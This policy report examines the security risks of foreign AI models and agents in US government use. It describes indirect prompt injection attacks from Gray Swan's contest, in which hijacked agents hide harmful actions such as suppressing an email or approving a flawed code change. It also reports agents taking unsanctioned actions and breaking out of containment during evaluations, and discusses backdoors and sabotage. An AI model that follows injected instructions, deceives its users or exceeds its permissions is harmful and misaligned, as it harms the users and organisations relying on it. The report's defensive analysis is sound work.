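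The security company Gray Swan ran a large public contest in which people attacked AI agents with indirect prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both did the harmful thing and hid it from the user. In one scenario, the attack had to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. All 13 models were vulnerable to some attacks. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Moonshot's Kimi K2 at 4.8%.

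Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the contestants' successful attacks against every model. Of these, 53% succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. The two American models, Nova and Claude, differed far more from each other than Nova did from Qwen. These figures are for models from 2025. Gray Swan has rerun the contest several times since, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection.

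### Why hijacking matters without bad intent

A successful hijacking shows that a model is too willing to follow instructions from strangers, but not that its developer wanted this. Anyone can use the weakness, including the developer's enemies. A developer could in theory leave a model weak on purpose, but the test result would be the same if the weakness came from carelessness. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses CAISI's new name, lists possible backdoors in adversaries' systems among the things the center evaluates, but hijacking tests do not check for them.

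For the user, the weakness still matters more as access grows, because a hijacked agent acts with all the permissions it has. An attacker can make an agent that can only read a calendar misreport a meeting, but hijacking one that holds cloud credentials in effect gives the attacker those credentials.

Choosing a more resistant model helps less against a persistent attacker than single-attempt success rates suggest. If someone plants 100 independent attacks, each with the success rate from Gray Swan's contest, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99% at Kimi K2's rate of 4.8% and still 39% at Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 0.5%. The true figures should be lower, because real attackers usually know less than the contestants, who could see the agent's whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. But Dziemian and colleagues note that an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day,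 and they call for defenses in the surrounding system as well as better training. Limiting what the agent can do protects against both hijacking and sabotage.

### Chinese base models in Western coding products

On March 19, 2026, Cursor released a coding model, Composer 2. The company said it had built the model by further training a base model, but did not name the base. According to the House committees' letter, within hours an outside developer found an identifier in Cursor's network traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor then confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the base, and its co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss." At the time, Cursor had more than a million daily users, and more than half of the Fortune 500 had adopted it.

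Cursor's reasons seem to have been commercial. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) notes that the company competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while depending on their models, and that Composer 2 was much cheaper to use than theirs. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that it used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an authorized commercial partnership. Buyers, however, learned about the base model from a stranger's investigation. On Cursor's own forum, in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a user quoted Kimi's license, which requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, and asked why Cursor had not done so.

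Cursor has since been more open. *A technical report on Composer 2* (Rush) names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and describes two stages of further training, first on data with an emphasis on code and then by trial and error on programming tasks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same Chinese weights. Cursor announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI (quoted in Digital Applied, 2026).

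A Cursor executive, Lee Robinson, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). The figure indicates how much work Cursor did, but not how much of Kimi's behavior survived. Further training can weaken any backdoor without removing it. The figure also doesn't settle whether Composer 2 counts as a Chinese model, a question that an American ban on products built with DeepSeek raises without defining the term.

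Just Security reports that Cursor and Windsurf, a competing coding tool, have both integrated models from Zhipu (now Z.ai), but it does not say which models or what customers were told. Cursor's own statements about Composer concern Moonshot's model, not Zhipu's.

Buyers who get a Chinese model from a large cloud provider may not learn much more about its safety. Just Security notes that Microsoft says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft" and leaves evaluation to the customer.

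The House committees asked Anysphere whether anyone had checked its Chinese models for backdoors, and if not, why not. They also asked what it was doing to tell users, in real time, which model was processing their data and where that model came from. The investigation was still going on at the end of July, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). Customers need this disclosure to follow an origin rule or decide how much access to give the tool, although it would not make a model safer.

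### What ordinary security measures cover

Companies already have ways to limit the damage from a careless employee or a faulty program, and most of them work on agents too.

The payroll company could run its agent in an isolated environment, such as a temporary virtual machine with a copy of the code, invented salary data and no internet access except to an approved list of software libraries. If the agent runs a harmful command, the company can delete the machine. But isolation doesn't contain the code the agent writes, which later runs on the real website. Isolation can also fail. UK AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a routine cyber evaluation. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so isolation has to be well built even when the model comes from a trusted origin.

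Narrow credentials limit what an agent can reach even if it gets past the barrier. The agent gets its own account, which expires when the task ends and can read the test database but not the real one. Narrow credentials are probably the most dependable measure, because they cap the damage whether the cause is sabotage, hijacking or a mistake. They cannot prevent misuse of the permissions the job requires. For example, an agent that manages a firewall must be able to open ports, and it may open the wrong one. Some permissions are also broader than they look. An agent allowed to edit a website's publishing script can do anything the script can do.

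Human review is the usual safeguard for the code itself, but its effectiveness depends on what people read. One attack in Gray Swan's contest told an agent to approve a code change and to say only that it improved diagnostics. A programmer who read the change might have caught the problem, but a manager who read only the note would not have. Dziemian and colleagues warn that logs of an agent's actions are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. Reviewers also miss subtle flaws in code written by honest colleagues. It makes sense to save their attention for code that handles logins, payments and permissions, and to require a second reviewer for it.

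Separate testing means checking the work with tools that the agent cannot change. An agent that writes both the code and its tests can write tests that the code will pass. Independent scanners find known types of flaw, though Booz Allen's *There are major risks with allowing Chinese LLMs to code* argues that traditional tools are not sophisticated enough for this kind of problem. A second model can help review the work, but some attacks work on many models. In the contest, one family of nearly identical attacks succeeded against nine models.

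CrowdStrike advises companies to test an agent thoroughly in the environment where they will use it. A ministry could give a model the same coding tasks with and without the ministry's name in the prompt and compare how often the code has flaws. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as the one for Tibet, it would need about 400 answers with the name and 400 without, which is affordable. This test can find a bias against the ministry, but not a trigger that nobody thought to include in the prompts.

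These measures work well together when the job is narrow. A Chinese model that proposes changes to a public website from an isolated machine, with no secrets and careful review, may carry less risk than an American model that runs commands on an administrator's laptop. The company would gain fairly little by banning the Chinese model because of its origin, and it would still have to fix the American model's setup.

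Restricted permissions and human review help much less when the job requires broad power. An agent that repairs a cloud network during an outage needs wide permissions and has to act before anyone can review each step. An agent that balances a power grid has to respond in seconds, and although fixed limits on voltage or load can block the most dangerous individual commands, a series of permitted commands may still cause a blackout. In these cases the operator has to rely on the model, and nobody can test for hidden sabotage well enough to justify that. An origin restriction is much easier to justify here, provided that the operator also asks whether any model should have the job.

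## The Pentagon and Homeland Security bans on DeepSeek

Congress banned DeepSeek models from Pentagon computers in December 2025, in the annual defense policy act. Another section of the act covers the intelligence agencies, and in 2026 the Department of Homeland Security issued an order for civilian agencies. None of these bans depends on how much a model can do or access. The Pentagon ban, for example, applies equally to an agent that balances a power grid and a program that summarizes old letters. The three bans also define the banned technology differently, so one department may have to delete software that another can keep.

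### What Section 1532 requires

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, a page in AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, reproduces the Pentagon's rule in full. The rule imposes two duties, one much stronger than the other.

The Secretary of Defense had 30 days, until mid-January 2026, to require the removal of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. The term means any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that backs DeepSeek, and any "successor" AI. It also covers AI from companies that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%.

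For other developers, the Secretary only had to "consider" issuing guidance within the same 30 days, and could comply by considering it and issuing none. That guidance could exclude AI from a "covered artificial intelligence company" if the Secretary found a risk to national security. A company is covered if it is domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, if one of those countries has unmitigated control or influence over it, or if it is on certain government lists, such as the list of Chinese military companies. Moonshot and Z.ai, both based in Beijing, meet this definition, but that alone does not exclude their models. Without such guidance, an office could replace a DeepSeek model with Moonshot's Kimi on the same machine without breaking Section 1532.

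Summaries of the law can easily omit this difference. AGORA's summary describes a ban on AI from covered companies, as if the mandatory part applied to all of them. A supplier who relied on it might drop Alibaba's Qwen from a Pentagon project even though the law doesn't require it, or assume that a competitor using Kimi had broken the law.

The law also binds contractors, but only in their Pentagon work. While a contract runs, the contractor may not use DeepSeek's AI "with respect to the performance" of that contract. A company that writes radar software for the Air Force therefore can't use a DeepSeek agent for that work, but its marketing department can use the same agent to write advertisements for civilian customers. If the Secretary issues guidance against another developer's AI, the same ban applies to that AI automatically.

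A harder case is a DeepSeek model that sorts all the company's email, since some of that email will be about the radar. Another is a program that the company wrote with DeepSeek's help two years ago and now sells to the Air Force. This sale is probably legal, because the company used the model before the contract began and finished code is not itself AI. But Just Security raised concerns about this same route, in which code written for a startup later ends up with a defense contractor.

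### Waivers that depend on purpose

The Secretary can waive the bans case by case for scientifically valid research, a term taken from a 2002 education law, and for evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security. The Secretary can also waive them for operational military activities, including counterterrorism and counterintelligence, and for "mission critical functions."

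The waivers for research and testing are hard to do without, because a laboratory cannot look for backdoors in a model it is not allowed to run. The other two waivers can favor the riskier use. An officer who wants DeepSeek in a system that helps direct air defenses can argue that the function is critical. An archivist who wants to use it on an offline computer for supply records from the 1970s cannot make that argument, because nothing critical depends on the records. Yet the archivist's model can reach almost nothing of value, while the officer's might be able to do serious harm.

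Access becomes relevant only after the Secretary decides to grant a waiver. The Secretary must then take whatever steps "the Secretary considers necessary" to reduce the risk. These could include using an isolated machine or narrow permissions, but the act requires no particular measure. It also offers no waiver simply because a use is harmless.

### The intelligence agencies' rule names an application

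The intelligence provision has a narrower target. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, as published by AGORA, required the Director of National Intelligence to write standards within 60 days for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service." The standards apply to national security systems run by an intelligence agency or someone acting for it. National security systems are roughly those that handle classified information or support military and intelligence work.

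Congress wrote "artificial intelligence" in Section 1532 but "application" here. "Application" suggests the chatbot on a phone, and "service" suggests DeepSeek's own servers. A copy of the weights running in an agency's own software is arguably neither, and a derivative model under another company's name fits the wording even less. Agencies generally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so DeepSeek's app would not work on them anyway. A downloaded copy would work there, and the text does not clearly cover it. The Director could still write broader standards, and a cautious security officer would probably keep the weights out too.

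The exceptions are for research and "national security purposes," and the second could cover most of what an intelligence agency does. However, Section 6604 requires the Director to write risk-mitigation standards for excepted uses in advance, whereas the Pentagon can set them separately for each waiver. The Director could make the standards stricter for agents with more access, which would turn the exceptions into something like a tiered rule.

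### Homeland Security's order

Homeland Security acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which set up a council to review risky suppliers. After the council makes a recommendation, Homeland Security can bar a supplier from civilian agencies, the Pentagon can bar it from defense agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence can bar it from intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

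Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes at length from the signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates and to take their products off approved-product lists and online purchasing sites. Agencies also had to "immediately" remove any products they already had or request an exception. The removal requirement also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations."

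The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the order does not ban use by private businesses or individuals. Contractors are a partial exception. Under a 2020 rule on govinfo, the government's document site, such an order can affect a private company's systems only to the extent that it applies to a federal contractor or subcontractor.

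The order also does not cover civilian agencies' national security systems or systems for compartmented intelligence. This leaves a small gap. None of the three bans clearly applies to a classified State Department system outside the department's intelligence bureau, because such a system belongs to neither the Pentagon nor an intelligence agency. Ordinary rules for classified systems probably keep DeepSeek off it anyway.

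### A deadline that passed before publication

The order is dated July 24, 2026, but the Federal Register, the government's official journal, did not publish it until October 20. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) dates Mullin's letter June 26 instead. July 24 is more likely right, because EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) and Bot Mutiny both take that date from the order's cover.

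The date matters because agencies had 60 days from issuance to request an exception. Counting from July 24, the period ended on September 22, four weeks before publication. If Homeland Security counts from publication instead, it ends on December 19. Johnson describes the rule as a requirement to apply 60 days in advance, but that does not match the wording Bot Mutiny quotes. Agencies presumably received the order in the summer, but an office that thinks of a safe use next year would have no obvious way to request an exception. The Pentagon's waivers have no closing date.

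A request needs a "compelling justification," such as harm to a mission-critical function or to the national interest. The agency also describes any other steps it would take to reduce the risk, such as using an offline machine. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, then approves or rejects the request in writing. Even if the risk were low, the agency would still have to show a compelling need for DeepSeek when dozens of other models can summarize letters.

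### The stated reasons mostly concern the hosted service

Reports disagree about whether Homeland Security explained its decision. Slashdot's *US Bans DeepSeek From Government Use* (2026), which draws on a BBC report, states that the department did not specify the threats behind it. But Bot Mutiny quotes from a section of the order headed "Summary of Risks from Source," so Mullin did give reasons. They describe possible threats rather than a particular incident, which may explain the disagreement. In September 2025, the Director of National Intelligence had issued an order under the same law against the Swiss software company Acronis. That order gave no reason, according to the National Law Review.

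Most of Mullin's reasons apply to the app and to DeepSeek's own servers. The servers are in China, where authorities have broad legal powers to access private companies' systems. Users give DeepSeek personal information when they open an account, and their prompts may contain sensitive government data. Security researchers had also found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over similar concerns about data collection and possible leaks.

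Of the quoted reasons, only the one-sentence warning that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" clearly applies to a copy that runs offline, and that risk exists with any downloaded model. The order therefore gives good reasons to ban the hosted service but extends the ban to the weights with almost no further argument. EconoTimes notes that Homeland Security does not allege that anyone breached federal data or that Chinese authorities saw any. A government need not wait for a breach to act, but without one the order rests on general features of Chinese law and of hosted software.

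Those features are not unique to DeepSeek. Johnson points out that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to other Chinese models and to American ones, and that DeepSeek is the only Chinese model the order names. On September 8, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of using American models' output on a huge scale to train their own. The order predates that accusation and does not rely on it, and copying an American model would not show that a Chinese one is unsafe to use.

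### How the three rules treat different uses

The table shows how each rule applies to the kinds of use from earlier sections, leaving out waivers and exceptions. The entries for the intelligence agencies are for national security systems.

| Use | Pentagon | Intelligence agencies | Civilian agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's weights in an offline summarizer | Banned | Unclear | Banned |
| Another company's model, fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights | Unclear | Probably allowed | Banned |
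| A coding agent that runs DeepSeek's weights locally | Banned | Unclear | Banned |
| Code that such an agent has already written | Probably allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| A Kimi agent with administrator credentials | Allowed unless the Secretary issues guidance | Allowed | Allowed |

The bans go further than the reasons for them, as the offline summarizer shows. The civilian procurement ban might not apply to an office that downloads free weights, since it may not have bought anything, but the duty to remove DeepSeek's products would. Both the Pentagon and the civilian agencies would have to delete the model even if it had no network connection and a clerk read every summary. With the invented figures from the first section, the expected loss from sabotage is $20, and the ban reduces it to $2 if the replacement is one-tenth as likely to be sabotaged.

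The coding agent is a much better target, since it may hold passwords and run commands. Removing it ends that danger but leaves the code it wrote. Under Section 1532 the Pentagon removes "artificial intelligence," so it would leave a payroll program with a weak login page, which is ordinary software. The civilian order could reach that program if "developed using DeepSeek implementations" includes software that DeepSeek helped to write. Gonzalez (2026), in *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*, describes the order as covering all technology built with DeepSeek, which fits this reading, but Bot Mutiny takes the phrase to mean products built on DeepSeek, such as a chatbot that runs its model.

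The broad reading would be nearly impossible to carry out. An agency would have to ask every software supplier whether any of its programmers had ever pasted in a function from DeepSeek, and most suppliers could not answer. The narrow reading is workable, but removing the agent leaves any flaws it introduced in the code. If an agent has worked on sensitive code, reviewing that code would probably improve security more than deleting the model.

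The last row is the oddest. An administrator can give a Kimi agent control of a civilian agency's cloud account without breaking the DeepSeek order, while a colleague has to delete an offline DeepSeek summarizer. Other rules might stop the administrator. For example, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration issued its own AI purchasing policy on October 1.

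### What counts as a DeepSeek derivative

In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to remove Chinese censorship. It is unclear whether Section 1532 covers this model. DeepSeek did most of the training but Perplexity did the last stage, so one can argue either way about whether DeepSeek "developed" the finished model. The section also refers to "successor" AI, which could mean any model descended from DeepSeek's or only the next version that DeepSeek releases. The civilian order covers R1 1776 much more clearly, as a third-party product developed using a DeepSeek model.

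A derivative can also contain none of DeepSeek's weights, because a developer can train another company's model on DeepSeek's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek did this with Meta's Llama, and CrowdStrike found that the resulting model was often more biased than the full R1, so traits can pass to a new model through answers alone. Section 1532 covers DeepSeek's Llama model because DeepSeek developed it. If a university in Ohio had trained Llama on the same answers, the Pentagon could probably use that model. The civilian order might cover both versions.

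But a rule against every model that has learned from DeepSeek's answers would have no clear limit. People post those answers online, and developers collect web pages to train new models, so many recent American models have probably been trained on some. A threshold might help in theory, but nobody knows where to set it. One based on a share of computing, like the figure Cursor gave for Composer 2, would measure effort rather than inherited behavior.

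The most practical definition would probably cover any model whose training started from DeepSeek's weights, however much training came later. Developers can check this in their own records, and if the new weights are public, outsiders can often check by comparing them with DeepSeek's. This definition would miss distilled models, but it would catch the models most likely to carry a backdoor that DeepSeek had planted in its weights. Congress could also include distilled models that were deliberately trained on a large set of DeepSeek's answers, since developers know when they have done this.

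Even a clear definition depends on honest disclosure. EconoTimes notes that DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license, which lets anyone change and sell the model. A company that offers such a model only through its own website does not have to mention DeepSeek to its users. Standard clauses in federal contracts help somewhat by requiring contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they use a banned supplier's products. But the law firm PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, written about the Acronis order, explains that contractors only have to look for information they already have and do not need to hire an outside investigator.

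A contractor whose coding tool was built on an undisclosed DeepSeek model could therefore search its files and truthfully report that it found nothing. Cursor's customers were once in a similar position, using a tool with an undisclosed Kimi base. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party implementations "a major tracking challenge."

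### The No Adversarial AI Act

The pending No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House and Senate in June 2025, would cover developers that the current bans leave out, but it would not distinguish between uses that differ in autonomy and access. The same acquisition council would publish a list of AI developed by foreign adversaries, and civilian and defense agencies would have to stop buying and using anything on it. A company could get off the list by showing that no foreign adversary controls it.

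The bill's exceptions closely resemble the Pentagon's waivers. They cover research and testing, counterterrorism and mission-critical work, so they too depend on why an agency wants a model, not on what the model can access. The bill would bar the archivist's offline summarizer from using Kimi and Qwen as well as DeepSeek. It had not become law when Congress passed Section 1532, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027. Officials also considered broader restrictions in July 2026, after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

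### The case for a flat ban

A flat ban is easy to follow. A network administrator can block DeepSeek's website, search computers for its model files and tell staff in one sentence what they may not use. Under a tiered rule, someone has to find out what each program can reach and decide how risky that is. The risk can also change after a program is approved. Someone may give a summarizer approved in March an email account in June so that it can send out its summaries, without knowing that the approval depended on its not having one.

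Judging each use can even cost more than banning every use. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agency runs 1,000 programs on one distrusted model. 950 resemble the $20 summarizer, and 50 resemble the agent with an expected loss of $50,000. Moving a program to a trusted model costs $500 and cuts its expected loss by 90%, while reviewing a program's access costs $1,000.

If the agency does nothing, its expected loss is about $2.5 million. If it moves every program, it pays $500,000 and still faces about $252,000 in expected losses, for a total of about $752,000. If it reviews every program and moves only the 50 agents, the total is about $1.29 million, mostly for reviews. The flat ban is cheaper, even though 95% of the programs moved were nearly harmless.

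The tiered approach costs less than a blanket ban if each review costs less than about $460. At $100 per review, it is much cheaper, with a total cost of about $394,000. A short form could cheaply establish that a machine has no network connection and that no program acts on the model's output. Judging whether a foreign government has a stake in the documents, as with bids for a port contract, would be harder. A sensible agency might therefore exempt a narrow class of offline uses that it can check with a form, and ban the rest without reviewing each one.

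A flat ban also spares officials from relying on inconclusive tests for hidden sabotage. An official who approves a DeepSeek agent because it passed a scan may be trusting a weak result. This risk is a good reason to keep any model from a distrusted developer away from power grids and cloud administration, but a weak reason to delete the offline summarizer, which is fairly safe even if the model is sabotaged.

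The argument also supports broader restrictions than Congress or Homeland Security adopted. If officials distrust DeepSeek because tests are inconclusive and Chinese law gives the state power over companies, the same reasoning applies to Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. A ban on one company is simple partly because it leaves out the others. Offices that lose DeepSeek may well switch to another cheap Chinese open-weight model, which would not clearly lower the chance of sabotage.

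Enforcing a ban is also harder than it looks. Agencies can easily block the app, but to find every third-party product that contains DeepSeek, they need a software inventory and honest answers from suppliers. They would need much of the same information for a tiered rule. Once an agency knows which of its programs contain a DeepSeek model, checking whether each one has passwords or a network connection adds fairly little work.

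## The US procurement clause that moved from a ban to a preference

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the federal government use, drafted contract clause 552.239-7001 as a much broader ban than the ones on DeepSeek. It would have barred all foreign AI, including models from Britain, France and Canada, from work under the contracts it covered. In June GSA proposed changing the clause to a preference for American models that would apply only where a model processes government data. A final version of the clause took effect on October 19.

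### The March ban

The March draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) required contractors to use "only American AI Systems," meaning those "developed and produced in the United States." It also prohibited AI components that non-US entities had made, developed or controlled. An American company that fine-tuned a model from France's Mistral would have broken this rule. An American company whose product used scikit-learn, a common machine-learning library that a French research institute helped to build, might have broken it too.

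The Pentagon can waive its DeepSeek ban for research and testing, but the March draft had no waivers. An agency and a contractor could agree to change several parts of the clause for a particular order, but not the part containing the ban.

Which contracts the ban would reach was less clear. Officials had to put the clause in contracts "for Artificial Intelligence capabilities," yet the ban covered any AI used in performing the contract. In *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), the law firm Jenner & Block warned that companies might have to comply even if they sold no AI and only used it in their own work. The firm also pointed out an exemption for common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. The exemption came from an earlier law that GSA used to define "AI system."

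GSA did not explain in the draft why it wanted to exclude allied countries. JD Supra's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* describes the clause as the latest step in a multi-year federal effort to steer agencies toward AI made in the United States. That is partly industrial policy, but it also has a security argument behind it. If an American developer tampers with a model, US courts can order it to hand over records and prosecutors can charge its staff. Those authorities have less power over a company in Paris and almost none over one in Beijing.

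Other parts of the draft protected government data directly. Contractors could not train models on it or move it from agreed premises without written consent. They also had to disclose whether they had modified a model to comply with a foreign regulatory framework. This disclosure could reveal changes made for Chinese censorship rules, but it would also reveal changes made for European privacy law, which are not a sign of sabotage.

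### The June preference

Industry immediately criticized the March draft for its broad scope and its ban on foreign AI, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). On June 17, GSA published a new draft in the Federal Register, with comments due by August 3.

The new draft applied only when a large language model would process "Government data," which is roughly what an agency puts into the model and what the model produces under the contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes two exemptions. One covered models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors. The other covered purchases in which the model was "incidental," a term GSA did not define, to the main thing the agency was buying.

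Where the clause applied, contractors had to "maximize" their use of models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate under US law. GSA set no quota, so a contractor with a good reason could presumably still have chosen a French model.

Chinese models faced a further obstacle. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that no foreign government should be able to compel disclosure of government data, and that companies under the "direction, influence or control" of an adversary government could not develop or operate the core model. The Commerce Department's list of adversaries includes China and Russia. But contractors were required to maximize their use of models that met certain criteria, and this rule was one of those criteria. It might therefore have banned Chinese models or only given contractors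 a strong reason to choose others.

### Foreign components and the four supplier roles

The June draft allowed "incidental foreign-developed components," such as open-source software and published research, on three conditions. The components could not introduce security risks or foreign control, the systems holding government data had to meet federal security requirements, and the contractor had to judge the risk by objective criteria such as ownership and hosting.

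This would allow scikit-learn, but it is less clear whether a whole model can be an incidental component. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) asked GSA how it would treat open-weight models with foreign contributors. A small foreign model that converts speech to text for an American model might be incidental, but Kimi would hardly be incidental to a product that is little more than a chat interface for it.

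The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked GSA to allow foreign open-weight models wherever the user meets security and data protection requirements. It argued that contractors often cannot trace a model's ancestry, because developers routinely fine-tune, distill and relabel models. However, GSA could require developers to tell their customers which weights they started from. The alliance's stronger argument was that GSA had not said how much foreign ancestry makes a model foreign. The draft does leave this gap, and the DeepSeek bans have a similar one. The alliance also said the draft would make American products built on open-weight models ineligible for government purchase, which describes the March ban better than the June preference.

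To divide up the duties, the June draft sorted suppliers into four roles. Crowell & Moring defines them as follows:

- The *LLM developer* designs, trains or makes available the base model.
- The *system operator* hosts the model and runs it.
- The *system integrator* selects the model and adapts it to a particular use, for example by writing its standing instructions.
- The *service provider* delivers the finished product to government users.

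The prime contractor, the company that signs with the government, had to pass a separate set of terms down to the suppliers in each role. Cursor's Composer 2 shows how this might have worked. Moonshot would have been the developer, Fireworks AI the operator, and Cursor both the integrator and the service provider. Cursor's further training might have made it a developer too.

A reseller offering this product to an agency would have needed Moonshot to accept the developer's terms or confirm in writing that it met them. A laboratory that gives its weights away has little reason to do either. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the move toward screening foreign ownership by risk but called the obligations for open-weight developers unworkable.

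### GSA's question about covert changes

GSA also asked the public whether the clause adequately addressed foreign ownership or control of a model, where changes could "covertly affect Government Data, outputs, or decisions" even if the contracting entity stayed the same.

Suppose an agency buys a hosted assistant from an American company, built on another laboratory's model. A foreign investor gains control of the laboratory, and the next update makes the assistant rate suppliers from the investor's country more favorably. The agency still has its contract with the same American company, so its paperwork doesn't show the change.

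The June draft relied mainly on notices. A contractor had to tell the agency 30 days before replacing a model or changing it to comply with foreign law. It also had seven days to report any change it discovered that increased bias or weakened safeguards. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected that contractors often know nothing about changes to a model unless the vendor publishes release notes. The coalition was complaining about the burden, but its objection also explains why notices would miss a covert change, since the contractor would not know there was anything to report.

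An agency that runs downloaded weights faces less risk from covert changes because it can record a digital fingerprint of the file and regularly check that the file still matches. This check can't detect sabotage that was there from the start. GSA's question therefore matters most for hosted services, including American ones. All three versions of the clause let the government run its own automated tests on a model. Repeating the same tests every month could reveal a general new slant, but probably not one that appears only in response to a trigger.

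### The final clause

GSA released the final wording at the end of September as a "class deviation" from its purchasing regulation. Will explains that this makes the wording policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which will include another comment period. Contracting officers could use it immediately and may also add it to existing contracts.

The final clause applies when the government buys a language model, a chatbot, an agentic system or a similar product in which the model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause does not apply to models that contractors use only in their internal systems, though contracting officers can make exceptions. This exemption seems to answer a complaint from the Business Software Alliance, which had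 wanted contractors to be free to test foreign models in isolation.

GSA dropped the four roles. Contractors now pass terms down only to subcontractors that handle government data, which removes much of the problem PSC raised. A laboratory that publishes model weights and never sees the data would not count as a subcontractor.

The final clause still has terms on a model's origin, ownership and foreign control, but contractors do not have to pass them down for open-source components or for "fully open" models, whose developers publish their training data and code as well as their weights. The exception does not cover models with only published weights, such as DeepSeek's and Moonshot's. The distinction makes some sense as a protection against sabotage, since outsiders can search published training data for poisoned documents, although an attacker may need so few that they would be very hard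 to find.

Nvidia had argued for going further. One of its executives wrote to GSA, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia has a commercial interest in this because it sells chips that run open models from any country. In August, Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Nvidia was also among the large companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

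Reactions to the final text were mostly positive but cautious. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) quotes an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, who called the text a stronger foundation for protecting government data. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, said that parts of the text could still keep technology companies out of government work.

### Three uses under each version

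The table assumes that the model in each case is foreign and that the agency buys through GSA.

| Use | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model built into a word processor | Probably exempt | Exempt | Covered if staff use it on government data |
| Offline summarizer of government files | Banned | Covered, with a preference for American models | Covered |
| Contractor's coding agent that sees no government data | Banned if the contract includes the clause | Probably exempt | Exempt unless the contracting officer decides otherwise |

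Exempting the word processor made little sense as a way to protect data. An official who uses its writing assistant to polish a confidential letter gives the model the whole letter, which leaves the country if the assistant runs on a foreign company's servers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted to extend the exemption to products that call a model through a programming interface, arguing that they present the same risk. The risks often differ, because a model on the official's own computer need not send the letter anywhere. GSA instead wrote the final clause to expressly cover document and productivity tools.

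Suppose a contractor supplies a disconnected computer on which a French open-weight model summarizes old case files. The March draft would have banned it. The June draft would have covered it because the model reads government data, even though the data cannot leave the machine. The French government could not compel the developer to disclose files it never had. But the developer is not a US company, so the contractor should have preferred an American model. A Chinese model might not have been allowed at all. If the agency's own staff downloaded the model for free, no version of the clause would apply, because there would be no contract.

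The coding agent is the hardest case. A contractor building a payroll website for an agency might use a coding agent based on Kimi and give it only invented salary data. Under the June draft, the contractor could argue that the agent saw no government data and was incidental to the purchase. But the draft also counted anything a model generated in performing the contract as government data, which might have included the agent's code. The final clause largely settles this by excluding contractors' internal tools. The agent can therefore write the login page for a federal payroll system without normally triggering the clause, and any flawed code it writes there will later run with access to real salaries.

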